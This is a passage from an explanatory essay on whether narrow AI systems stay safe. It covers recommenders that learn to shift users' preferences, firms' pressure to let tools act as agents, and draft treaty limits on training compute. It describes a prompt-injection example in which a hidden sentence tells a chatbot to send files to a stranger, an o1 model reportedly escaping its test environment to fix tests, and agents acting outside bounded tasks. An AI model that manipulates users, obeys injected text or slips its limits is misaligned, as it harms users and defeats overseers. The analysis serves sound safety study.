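Swapping a whole feed also changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. A chronological feed might contain fewer angry posts but also fewer interesting ones. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2025 study by changing only the position of posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Their browser extension moved these posts up in X's algorithmic feed for some users and down for others. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. So ranking can affect polarisation when it changes how many of the posts responsible for it people see.

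Facebook in 2020 also had different users, content and rules from X in 2023, so a result from one may not hold on the other.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people. They can't measure how ranking changes what politicians and newspapers write, because writers respond to the feed that most people see. If the angriest version of a press release reaches the most readers, an experiment that gives some users a calmer feed still has to use press releases written for the angrier one. The total effect of engagement ranking could therefore be larger than these studies can detect. It could also be smaller in the long run if people learn to discount what they see.

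### Ranking for something other than engagement

A platform could ask people what they want to see. Suppose X occasionally asked users whether they were glad to have seen a post, trained a model to predict the answer, and gave that prediction a weight of 1. If the predicted chance of a "yes" is 60% for the photograph and 20% for the insult, their scores become 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 and 0.26 + 0.20 = 0.46. The photograph now ranks higher, even with the engagement terms unchanged.

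Milli and colleagues tested ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. The resulting feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side. But people tend to say they prefer posts they agree with, so the ranking may have strengthened echo chambers. Stated preferences are a better proxy than replies for what people want, but what people want may not be good for them or for public debate.

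What users value on reflection is harder to measure than engagement. A platform gets millions of likes without asking for them, while few people answer surveys, and those who do may describe the reader they would like to be. Someone might say she wants more long articles about tax policy and then never open one. Engagement data have the opposite weakness, because they record what she did late at night but not what she thinks of it the next morning. A ranking that uses both would at least combine sources with different errors.

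Moving hostile posts down the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did, doesn't require a survey, but somebody has to decide what counts as hostile, and that decision is political. A classifier that mislabels strong criticism of a government as partisan hatred would push down posts that voters ought to see. X's rules against repetition are easier to defend because they don't depend on a post's content.

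Another approach lets users set the objective themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that shows users how it ranks posts and lets them change the ranking. MySky grew partly out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a project on alternative ways to rank feeds. It gives people much more control than a "not interested" button, but it is unclear how many will use it. On X, where choosing the chronological feed takes one click, three quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment were using the default.

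The larger obstacle is that a company funded by advertising loses income if its users are happier but leave sooner. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to keep using X, and those who got a chronological feed in Meta's experiment used its platforms less. A competitor that keeps the old ranking may gain some of the time those users would have spent. Companies do sometimes accept such losses, as X presumably does with its variety rules. But an outside researcher who finds a better ranking can't make a platform use it, whereas a delivery firm is usually glad to learn that its routes are inefficient.

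### Books, routes and research papers

Most recommenders have much less influence than a social media feed. For example, one might suggest papers to a biologist. She knows her subject and can tell from the abstract within a minute whether a paper is useful. She also learns about papers from colleagues and from the references in other papers, so she has some idea of what the software misses. If it starts making bad suggestions, she stops using it and loses very little.

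The five conditions for trusting an objective show how far this is from a feed:

| Condition | Papers for a biologist | Social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| The objective covers what matters | Mostly, since she wants relevant papers | Poorly, since it counts reactions, whatever their cause |
| A separate checker exists | She can judge each paper herself | Outside experiments are rare and slow |
| Output doesn't change what the system measures | Partly, since recommended papers get more readers and citations | No, since people follow and reply to what it shows them |
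| The system can take few actions | Yes | Yes, but it takes them many times a day for each user |
| People notice failures and can reverse them | Mostly | Often not, and some effects outlast the algorithm |

Even the paper recommender could cause problems if every biologist used it and it favoured papers that many people had already read. A few papers would get most of the attention, and good work by unknown authors would be overlooked. X boosts small authors to try to reduce the same problem. A field that relies on one recommender should worry about this, but a biologist with several ways of finding papers can safely ignore it.

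The type of item recommended matters less than what the owner gains from users and how easily they can leave. A library gains nothing by keeping a reader up late. A bookshop earns money when she buys and may push books with a high profit margin, but she'll shop elsewhere if she regrets too many purchases. A film service with a monthly fee needs her to stay subscribed, so it has some interest in whether she enjoys what she watches. A feed that sells advertising earns a little more from each extra minute she spends on it, including minutes she regrets. The same feed would be less worrying if its users paid the owner and could easily leave.

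The stakes also depend on what people use a recommender for. Half of American adults say they get news from social media at least sometimes, and for a quarter it is the main source. A ranker that once harmlessly sorted holiday photographs can become part of how people learn about a war, without any change to its code. The people who could notice a problem may also not be the ones it harms. If a feed makes its users more hostile to some group, members of that group suffer even if they have never opened the app, and user satisfaction won't reflect that harm.

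## Can a recommender learn to change what its users want?

A recommender can get more clicks by finding items that suit a user's tastes, or by changing those tastes to make them easier to suit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes social media algorithms have learned to change people. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he says the way to get the most clicks is to send someone a sequence of content that "turns them into somebody else", who is more likely to click on whatever comes next.

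The algorithm needs no understanding of people to do this. In a podcast for the World Economic Forum, Russell explains that it has no information that human beings exist. It represents each person as a click history, perhaps the last 1,000 items she saw and whether she clicked on each. The algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next item based on that history, and training favours the policy that gets the most clicks in the long run. If some sequences of items make people more predictable, and predictable people click more, training will favour those sequences. Russell thinks the companies did not intend this. He has also suggested that people with extreme political views are especially predictable, in which case training would favour making moderate users more extreme.

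### One click or ten

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the items she sees about topic B and 50% of those about topic A. Her interest in B never changes, but each item she sees about A raises her click rate for A by ten percentage points, up to 90%. The recommender will show her ten items.

A short-sighted ranker, which maximises the chance of the next click, shows B every time and gets 10 × 0.6 = 6 expected clicks. Showing A ten times gets more:

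*0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (6 × 0.9) = 8*

A long-sighted ranker, which maximises clicks over all ten items, would therefore learn to show A. Showing A gets 0.1 fewer clicks than showing B on the first item, but after three items both have a total of 1.8 clicks. The ranker therefore gains from changing what the user wants only if it counts clicks over at least four items. It can discover this by trial and error, because the user clicks more after seeing several items about A.

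A short-sighted ranker has no incentive to change the user's tastes, but they may still change. Suppose it occasionally tests another topic and happens to show her A twice. Her click rate for A is now 70%, so the ranker shows A from then on, and she ends up with the same tastes as under the long-sighted ranker. Unlike the short-sighted ranker, a long-sighted one can also learn to show her items she dislikes now if they will make her click more later.

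### Three simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that keeping a system short-sighted is surprisingly hard. Auto-induced distributional shift means changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by 0.5 points immediately and raised it by 1 point in the next round. A program whose objective covers only the current round should never cooperate, and the basic versions did not. The researchers then trained many copies at once, regularly replacing the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate, although each one's objective still covered only the current round, because selection favoured copies whose earlier cooperation had raised their scores.

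Krueger and colleagues largely fixed this by moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that a different program collected the reward for each investment. The fix did not work well in their simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Selecting the best-performing recommenders made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further.

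This finding could matter even for companies whose rankers only predict the next click. A company that tests two rankers for two months and keeps the one with more activity is also selecting for long-term results, though much more slowly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a program that did plan ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Some research suggests that seeing opposing views can make people more polarised, so in the simulation each opposing article increased a user's chance of clicking on articles from her own side. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others.

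The program spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' preferences didn't respond to this treatment, and the program showed them centrist articles.

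This manipulation earned the program little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. But repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to predict and prevent such changes before a company releases a recommender. They scored the items that simulated users chose by three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random.

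| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but the items users chose had almost no value when judged by their starting preferences. The penalty made the recommender count all three scores equally, which prevented the most extreme changes but lowered engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

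A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained on these predictions had a total score of 15.5, almost as high as the 16.1 it achieved with access to the simulated users. The model overestimated the total for the unpenalised long-sighted recommender, predicting 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3, but it still ranked the penalised one higher.

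In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how recommendations changed users. The results are good evidence that learning algorithms can exploit such an effect if it exists, but weak evidence about how real people change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) criticises recent models of changing preferences because they have a limited basis in psychology and make implausible predictions.

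### Do real platforms plan ahead?

Some recommenders do maximise rewards over a whole session. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test, similar to the ten-item example, that compared such a ranker with one that maximised only the next reward. Users of the whole-session ranker watched 8.85% more videos and had 15.81% more "long" watches, meaning those of at least ten seconds.

Other companies plan beyond a single session. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, used reinforcement learning to strengthen long-term relationships between viewers and video creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that in a test on 20% of users, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Pinterest tested a ranking that uses predictions of whether people will come back to an item they have seen. *Save, Revisit, Retain*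 (2025) reports that the number of active users rose by 0.08% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

These figures measure engagement, not whether anyone's tastes changed. People may have watched more because the new ranker matched their existing tastes better or put the videos in a better order. In the *RecoMind* test, planning stopped at the end of the session, which probably left little time to change anyone's tastes permanently.

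These explanations are hard to distinguish using click records. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs, but the recommender can't distinguish them from their clicks. If Bob later starts reading about national politics, the recommender may have made him interested, or an election may have.

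A better test would randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a long-sighted ranker for several months and then give everyone the same feed. If the two groups still chose different things, the rankers had probably affected their tastes differently.

Even this wouldn't prove that the long-sighted ranker had learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A researcher can create those conditions in a simulation but not on a real platform. The field experiment on X has the same limitation, since a ranker that only predicts reactions to each post could have changed users' opinions without any long-term strategy.

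Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell calls the available data suggestive rather than conclusive. He blames this on the companies, which don't share their records. He says even Facebook's own oversight board has no access to them.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can accept that the mechanism works in principle and still doubt that it matters much today. Changing what people like is much harder than showing them what they already like. The extra clicks from changing someone's tastes may be so few, and come so late, that a training algorithm can't distinguish them from the effects of everything else in that person's life. Vendrov and Nixon, who argued for better-aligned recommenders, later conceded that the evidence linking recommenders directly to concrete harms was weak and speculative.

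There are also simpler explanations for polarisation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many problems with social media come from a combination of design and human behaviour. American politicians, for example, learned that incivility gets attention. This can happen even if no ranker optimises for anything beyond the next click.

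The argument about noise is less convincing for the largest platforms. Kuaishou could detect a 0.021% change in retention because its test covered so many people. But measuring which of two rankers keeps more users is much easier than learning which sequence of videos will change a particular person.

Users can also resist a recommender's influence by clicking less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. Suppose she starts at −1 and a platform keeps showing her articles at +1. If she keeps clicking as before, her opinion settles at a weighted average of the two. With 70% of the weight on her original opinion, that is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. If she gradually stops clicking, her opinion returns to −1, but she has also stopped using the platform. She can instead reduce her clicking just enough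 to keep the change in her opinion within a limit she chooses.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that clicking less can be worthwhile in the long run for people who value keeping their original opinion. But it helps only if they notice that their opinion is changing, which is hard when the change happens over several months.

### Recommenders built on language models

Russell expects better AI to make the problem worse, because a system with information about human psychology could find more effective ways to influence people. Recommenders built on large language models seem closer to such a system, since these models learn from large amounts of text about people.

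Recent work on recommenders mostly addresses other questions. *RAIE* (2026) treats users' changing interests as something a recommender must keep up with, regardless of what caused the change. If the recommender helped cause the change, adapting to it completes a feedback loop. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) uses "preference drift" to mean a change in the recommendations, rather than the change in users' preferences that concerns Russell. This drift occurs when somebody adds a demographic fact about the user to the prompt without changing the user's history.

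Neither study tests whether a language model can learn to change what its users want. A model that ranks items on request, and isn't trained on the results, gets no reward for changing what users want. A company would create that incentive if it trained the model to maximise long-term engagement.

### Which preferences should count?

In the ten-item example, topic A could be jazz or conspiracy theories. The clicks would be the same, but most people would welcome a recommender that taught them to love jazz.

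A rule against changing preferences would be too strict because, as Russell points out, reading the *Financial Times* changes people's preferences too. People generally think university and travel change a person for the better and cults for the worse, but Russell knows of no good general rule for telling these cases apart.

Judging a recommender by its users' original preferences would count a new love of jazz as a failure, but using their later preferences would approve any change that succeeded. As Russell says, people radicalised by social media don't resent it, because they believe they were wrong before.

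Carroll and colleagues' comparison with random recommendations avoids both problems, but a random selection isn't neutral. If 80% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, a random recommender will mostly show gossip. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan observe in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, so clicks can't settle the question either.

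*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may change people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a reference system. In the ten-item example, a limit of 20 percentage points would allow only two items about A. Showing them would lose the ranker a tenth of a click, so it would not start. But the limit would block a shift towards jazz as much as one towards conspiracy theories, and somebody would still have to choose the reference system.

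Russell suggests that platforms find out what users want to be like. Someone who doesn't like jazz yet but wants to could then ask for more of it. This works best for new users, because a person who has used the same feed for ten years may give an answer that the feed helped to shape. The case for narrow AI also relies on people noticing when a system goes wrong, but a user whose tastes have changed to suit the recommender may be satisfied with it and not complain.

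## Do narrow systems stay narrow?

The case for using narrow systems without solving alignment depends on those systems keeping the limits that made them safe. Those limits can disappear without anyone changing the objective. A firm may let a program act without approval because waiting for a person costs money, or somebody may connect two programs that are harmless separately. A task that sounds narrow may turn out to need broad abilities. A company may also replace a specialised program with a general-purpose model.

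Giving a narrow system direct control and replacing it with a more general one remove different safeguards. A route optimiser that gains control of the vans still has information only about roads and parcels, while a chatbot that takes over the planning has far broader abilities, even if it only gives advice.

### Why firms let programs act

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outperform systems that advise. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure comes from software buyers, who mostly want results rather than advice.

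Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the remaining steps take up more of the total time, so further improvements to that step help less and less. Suppose an optimiser takes 50 minutes to plan a day's routes and a dispatcher takes 10 minutes to check them. Removing her check would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50. If new software then cuts the planning to one minute, the total falls to 11 minutes, and removing her check would make the process 11 times as fast. The firm now has a much stronger reason to remove the check, even though it takes no longer than before.

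In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed. Firms therefore keep people out of most decisions, and losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong. Gwern gives the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

Human reviewers may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", players may consult chess programs during a game. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because of their opponents' human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

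The strength of this pressure depends on how much speed is worth. A delivery firm whose vans leave at eight can finish its plan the night before, so the dispatcher's ten minutes cost the firm little beyond her wages. A laboratory that waits days for a blood sample gains nothing if its genome software prescribes a drug in seconds. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to remain.

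Competition can also remove human review while leaving other limits in place. One trader who joined a discussion of these arguments said that his industry uses some of the most autonomous AI, but that firms tightly restrict which actions it can take. Similarly, operators of Google's cooling controller stopped approving each setting, but the software can still only adjust the cooling within their limits.

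### Does acting make a system more capable?

Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because a program that chooses its own data can learn more from less data. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a bacterium, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 units. A program that receives results for randomly chosen doses needs roughly 2,000 tests to narrow the answer to a range of one unit. A program that chooses each dose can start at 500 and halve the range with each test, so after 10 tests the range is 1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰, or just under one unit.

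More generally, an agent can always choose to only report its answers, as a tool does. Given enough data to learn when acting is useless, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool, and sometimes better.

This is a good argument for letting programs choose their data, but choosing a dose barely counts as an action. The program can print "500 units" and a technician can decide whether to run the test, without losing any of the saving. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices made entirely inside the computer, such as which part of an image to process more carefully or which examples to train on next. These choices make a system more capable without giving it any control over people or machines.

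Some critics expect tools and agents to specialise. Training a model to predict fixed data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into ability, so the most capable part of a future system might be a predictor that runs only when called. Drexler similarly expected narrow services to win commercially despite the advantages of agents. But turning a capable predictor into an agent takes very little work, so the predictor is reassuring only if people don't do this.

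### An agent in a few lines of code

A language model on its own receives text and returns text. To make it an agent, a programmer writes a short loop:

1. The program sends the model a goal and asks for the next step.
2. It carries out that step, for example by running a web search or a command.
3. It adds the result to the text and asks the model what to do next.
4. It repeats this until the model reports that it has finished.

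By one account, someone connected OpenAI's language model to a command line in June 2020, within weeks of outsiders gaining access to the model. AutoGPT later used much the same design.

The loop contains no plan, so it works only because the model can already write one. A DNA comparison program in the same loop would just produce more DNA comparisons. This is why a combination of narrow programs is usually no more alarming than the programs are separately.

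Narrow systems do not always stay narrow when they are connected to other programs. Suppose a platform connects a recommender, which predicts clicks, to a program that generates pictures. The recommender used to choose from pictures people had made. The combined system can generate thousands of new ones, keep those with the highest predicted clicks and produce variations on them. The limited supply of pictures had restrained the recommender, although nobody had written it down as a constraint. Testing the two programs separately would not reveal this. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue for this reason that safety is a property of a whole deployment, including its tools, interfaces and operators, rather than of a model.

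*Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger way for a tool to become an agent. Suppose the owner of a very capable planning tool asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources he controls, such as money, energy and staff. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act as an agent, and the owner could turn it into one by following good advice.

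This argument applies only to a planner that can represent itself as a resource. A route optimiser chooses among vans, drivers and roads, so it cannot produce a plan that puts itself in charge. A general-purpose model could easily suggest putting itself in charge if a manager asked it how to run a business more cheaply.

### Tasks that sound narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some jobs require broad abilities in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say senior people in AI once suggested to them that a very persuasive AI, with no robots or laboratory, could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development just by talking.

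Yudkowsky and Soares object on ethical grounds to building an AI to persuade politicians, but their main objection is about the abilities it would need. To persuade a wary politician, a system would have to predict how she might react to many different messages and find the few that work. A system that can do this for people in general can probably use the same reasoning on other problems, including how to escape its operators' control. They say this should be no more surprising than an AI trained to drive red cars also being able to drive blue ones. And if ordinary good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can make them now without the AI.

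They also consider an AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. This design is much safer because nobody has to read the output or be persuaded by it. They object that nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. Anyone who could turn the English sentence "This system is safe to use" into precise mathematics would already understand AI well enough to design a safe one. A worldwide ban on every AI except proof-writers might work, but the protection would then come from the ban.

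They conclude from cases like these that plans for using AI to save the world are either narrow or effective, but not both. They point out that computers beat the best humans at chess in the 1990s without much effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a large economic effect.

### Are useful tools always general?

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion concerns only whether a narrow system can stop others from training a dangerous model. AlphaFold and DeepVariant, two narrow tools already in use, couldn't stop a company on another continent from doing that, but they matter a great deal to biology. The argument gives no reason to think that narrow AI can't help to cure diseases or save fuel.

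A system too narrow to prevent every dangerous project in the world can still do serious damage, because causing one disaster may take only a single skill. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that has powerful biological abilities and little else.

People have often been wrong about which tasks need general ability. The AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI has solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people expected. He has also suggested that narrow systems might become good at emotional manipulation even if they can't win arguments, because developers can collect plenty of data on how people react, manipulating one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly.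 If he is right, the red-car argument fails for some kinds of persuasion, and a system could be dangerous to its audience without being capable enough to concern safety researchers.

### When narrow training fails

A developer who wants a narrow system may still have to train it broadly. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task. A network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to work out whether 16 particular digits contain an odd or even number of ones. The 16 digits fall into four groups of four, and the researchers could also train the network to give the answer for each group.

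None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-digit problem had learned it after 2 billion examples. When training also included the four smaller problems, 27 of 40 networks learned it, most within about 200 million examples. The likely reason is that a network can solve the small problems first and then combine the answers. For example, if three groups each have an odd number of ones and the fourth has an even number, the total number of ones is odd.

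The researchers call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in practice. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a huge collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often.

Developers could instead train a broad model and then remove what they don't need. Bengio and colleagues recommended something similar for building safer agents. Michaud and colleagues tried it on networks that had learned two unrelated skills, deleting the units that contributed least to the skill they wanted to keep. The other skill often seemed to disappear, but some of it came back after a little more training. They removed it much more thoroughly, at least in this small example, by adding a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero before deleting any.

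If the unwanted abilities are only dormant in a supposedly narrow system made from a general one, a customer who trains the system further on their own data could accidentally restore some of those abilities.

### When a general-purpose model takes over the job

General-purpose models have begun to replace specialised software even where it worked. Michaud and colleagues say that the most competent systems in any domain are now general ones, and that most new specialised models are general models with some extra training. This is too strong for biology, where the leading programs for finding variants and predicting their effects still learn from biological data, but it is closer to the truth for text and code.

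The three usual examples of safe applications have changed to different degrees:

- **Recommendation.** X's ranking model is still a narrow system, although its design comes from a language model. X's use of Grok itself to predict whether posts break its rules is a real substitution.
- **Data analysis.** A researcher who once needed a statistics package can give a chatbot a spreadsheet and ask what it shows. The model writes the code, runs it and describes the result. Comparing genomes has changed much less, because the established programs are fast, cheap and easy to check.
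- **Optimisation.** The language model in AlphaEvolve helped to design the rule that schedules Google's computers, but it doesn't have to run that rule.

AlphaEvolve's arrangement is the safest of these ways to use a general-purpose model, because engineers can read the finished rule, test it and keep it unchanged for years. When a chatbot plans each day's routes itself, every plan comes from a broad and poorly understood model, and a good record on ordinary days is weaker evidence of how it will handle a strange request.

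Specialised programs are also protected because they don't take instructions from their data. Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot to summarise a folder of papers, and one paper contains a hidden sentence telling the reader to send the folder to a stranger. The chatbot may treat this as a request. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and Kasneci and Kasneci consider it evidence that many AI systems can't reliably separate data from instructions. If BLAST were given the same sentence, it could only treat the letters as amino acids and look for a similar protein.

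### Models that call tools

The hidden sentence does little harm if the chatbot can only write a summary, but it becomes dangerous if the chatbot can send email. To let a model use a tool, developers give it a list of functions, such as "search files" or "send message". The model writes the name of a function and the details of the request, and other software carries it out.

Kasneci and Kasneci write that "tool use turns model mistakes into state changes". A model that misreads a date in a report produces a wrong sentence, which a reader may correct. If the same model manages a hospital's bookings, it may cancel an operation by mistake.

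Companies add these tools because customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic for ordinary business reasons. It also argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents, and cites a case where OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

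Telling an agent to stay within a task is a much weaker safeguard than making it unable to leave. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents given bounded test tasks acted outside them in July 2026. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

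Kasneci and Kasneci recommend separating the model that proposes an action from the software that authorises it. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need approval from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. In the hospital, the model might send a reminder by itself, but need a clerk's approval to move an appointment and confirmation from the surgeon's own system to cancel an operation.

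This restores some of what the specialised program had, because it limits the model's actions and requires a person to approve the important ones. But that person may become less careful over time. If 1% of the model's proposals are wrong and the clerk sees 100 a day, she catches about one mistake daily and has a reason to keep reading. If only 0.01% are wrong, she may go months without seeing one. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. People may first notice the gap in a serious case.

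### Can easily measured goals crowd out the rest?

Even if every tool stays narrow, thousands of them might together push a society towards whatever is easy to measure. Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI risk, argued about a version of this worry.

Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which people hand more and more decisions to systems shaped by trial and error. Such systems are best at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. For example, police can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones. A powerful optimiser could lower the count by suppressing complaints and hiding police failures, making residents feel safer than they were.

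Ngo at first read this as a warning about narrow, non-agentic AI and found it unconvincing. To suppress complaints despite determined opposition, a system would have to plan over months and anticipate what journalists and politicians might do. It is hard to see how anyone could train a narrow system to do that. A system that could do it would be a general agent, and the usual worries about misaligned agents would apply. He also doubted that competition is strong enough to force such tools on everyone, since large companies have cash to spare and governments can punish them. He made an exception for a few areas, such as addictive news feeds, but even there he expected a large public health problem at worst, because people learn that a product is addictive and find ways to avoid it.

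Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow systems. In his scenario the AI understands the world in detail, while people work by trial and error, keeping whichever system scores best without knowing how it gets its results. Ngo then stopped fully endorsing his own criticism and removed it from one of the two published copies of his essay.

Ngo and Christiano then disagreed about whether slower, more careful measurements would help much. Ngo distinguished the cheap measurements that developers use in training from the expensive ones that people can use later to judge a working system. The police force might train its software on weekly crime reports, while independent researchers surveyed residents every year. Software that had never trained on the surveys would have had little opportunity to learn to fool them. Christiano thought developers would keep adjusting their systems until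 the surveys looked good too, and a good survey result doesn't guarantee a safe city. Ngo became more sympathetic to this argument, but he thought years of trial and error would be too slow to have much influence on what systems learn.

Ngo and Christiano used Facebook's news feed as one of their test cases. Ngo thought the feed steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast. In his view, if the feed polarises people, this is due to an accidental link between clicks and anger, and a more capable feed wouldn't necessarily polarise them more. He was more concerned about companies that test several versions of a product and keep the winner. Running these tests on more people for longer would steer society towards whatever the companies were selecting for, even though no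 single version planned anything.

Easily measured goals can displace better ones on a smaller scale without any agent, as happened with the hospital software that ranked patients by cost. But that software couldn't hide its results from researchers or argue for keeping its objective. Narrow software can't defend a bad measure by itself, though a company that profits from the measure may defend it.

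## How do laws and treaty drafts tell narrow AI from dangerous AI?

Governments that want to restrict dangerous AI without losing useful tools need a test that officials can apply. The rules they have passed or considered mostly classify systems by the amount of computation used to train them, their purpose, or their effects on people. The same program can count as dangerous under one of these tests but not under another.

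### A limit on training computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence. The team defines this as AI with superhuman abilities sufficient to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

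The draft counts floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |

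A stricter limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist.

Sixteen H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty would require anyone with a larger cluster to keep it in a monitored facility, so it would rarely affect hobbyists or small laboratories.

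Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy, which inspectors can count in advance. The proxy becomes less accurate over time because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today might take only 10²⁴ in two years, and would then be within the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) similarly notes that a cap on computation would not pause AI development by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

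### Which research could continue?

Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, training methods that would avoid monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The article lists medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling, robotics for specific tasks, and "other specialized applications". Genomics, recommenders and route planning would presumably fall into that last category.

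The test depends on what the research produces, so a narrow tool can fail it. For example, an engineer may use an ordinary optimiser to arrange the circuits on a chip that controls a washing machine. Her work would be restricted, even with the same software and objective, if the chip trained AI models and her layout made it more efficient. AlphaEvolve would be harder to classify, because it has improved both delivery routes and the training of Google's general-purpose models.

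### Would the treaty allow another Evo 2?

Evo 2, the model that predicts and writes DNA, is a good test of the computation limit. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (a weight in the model) and every token (here, a letter of DNA). About two of these produce the prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weight. The full model has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters:

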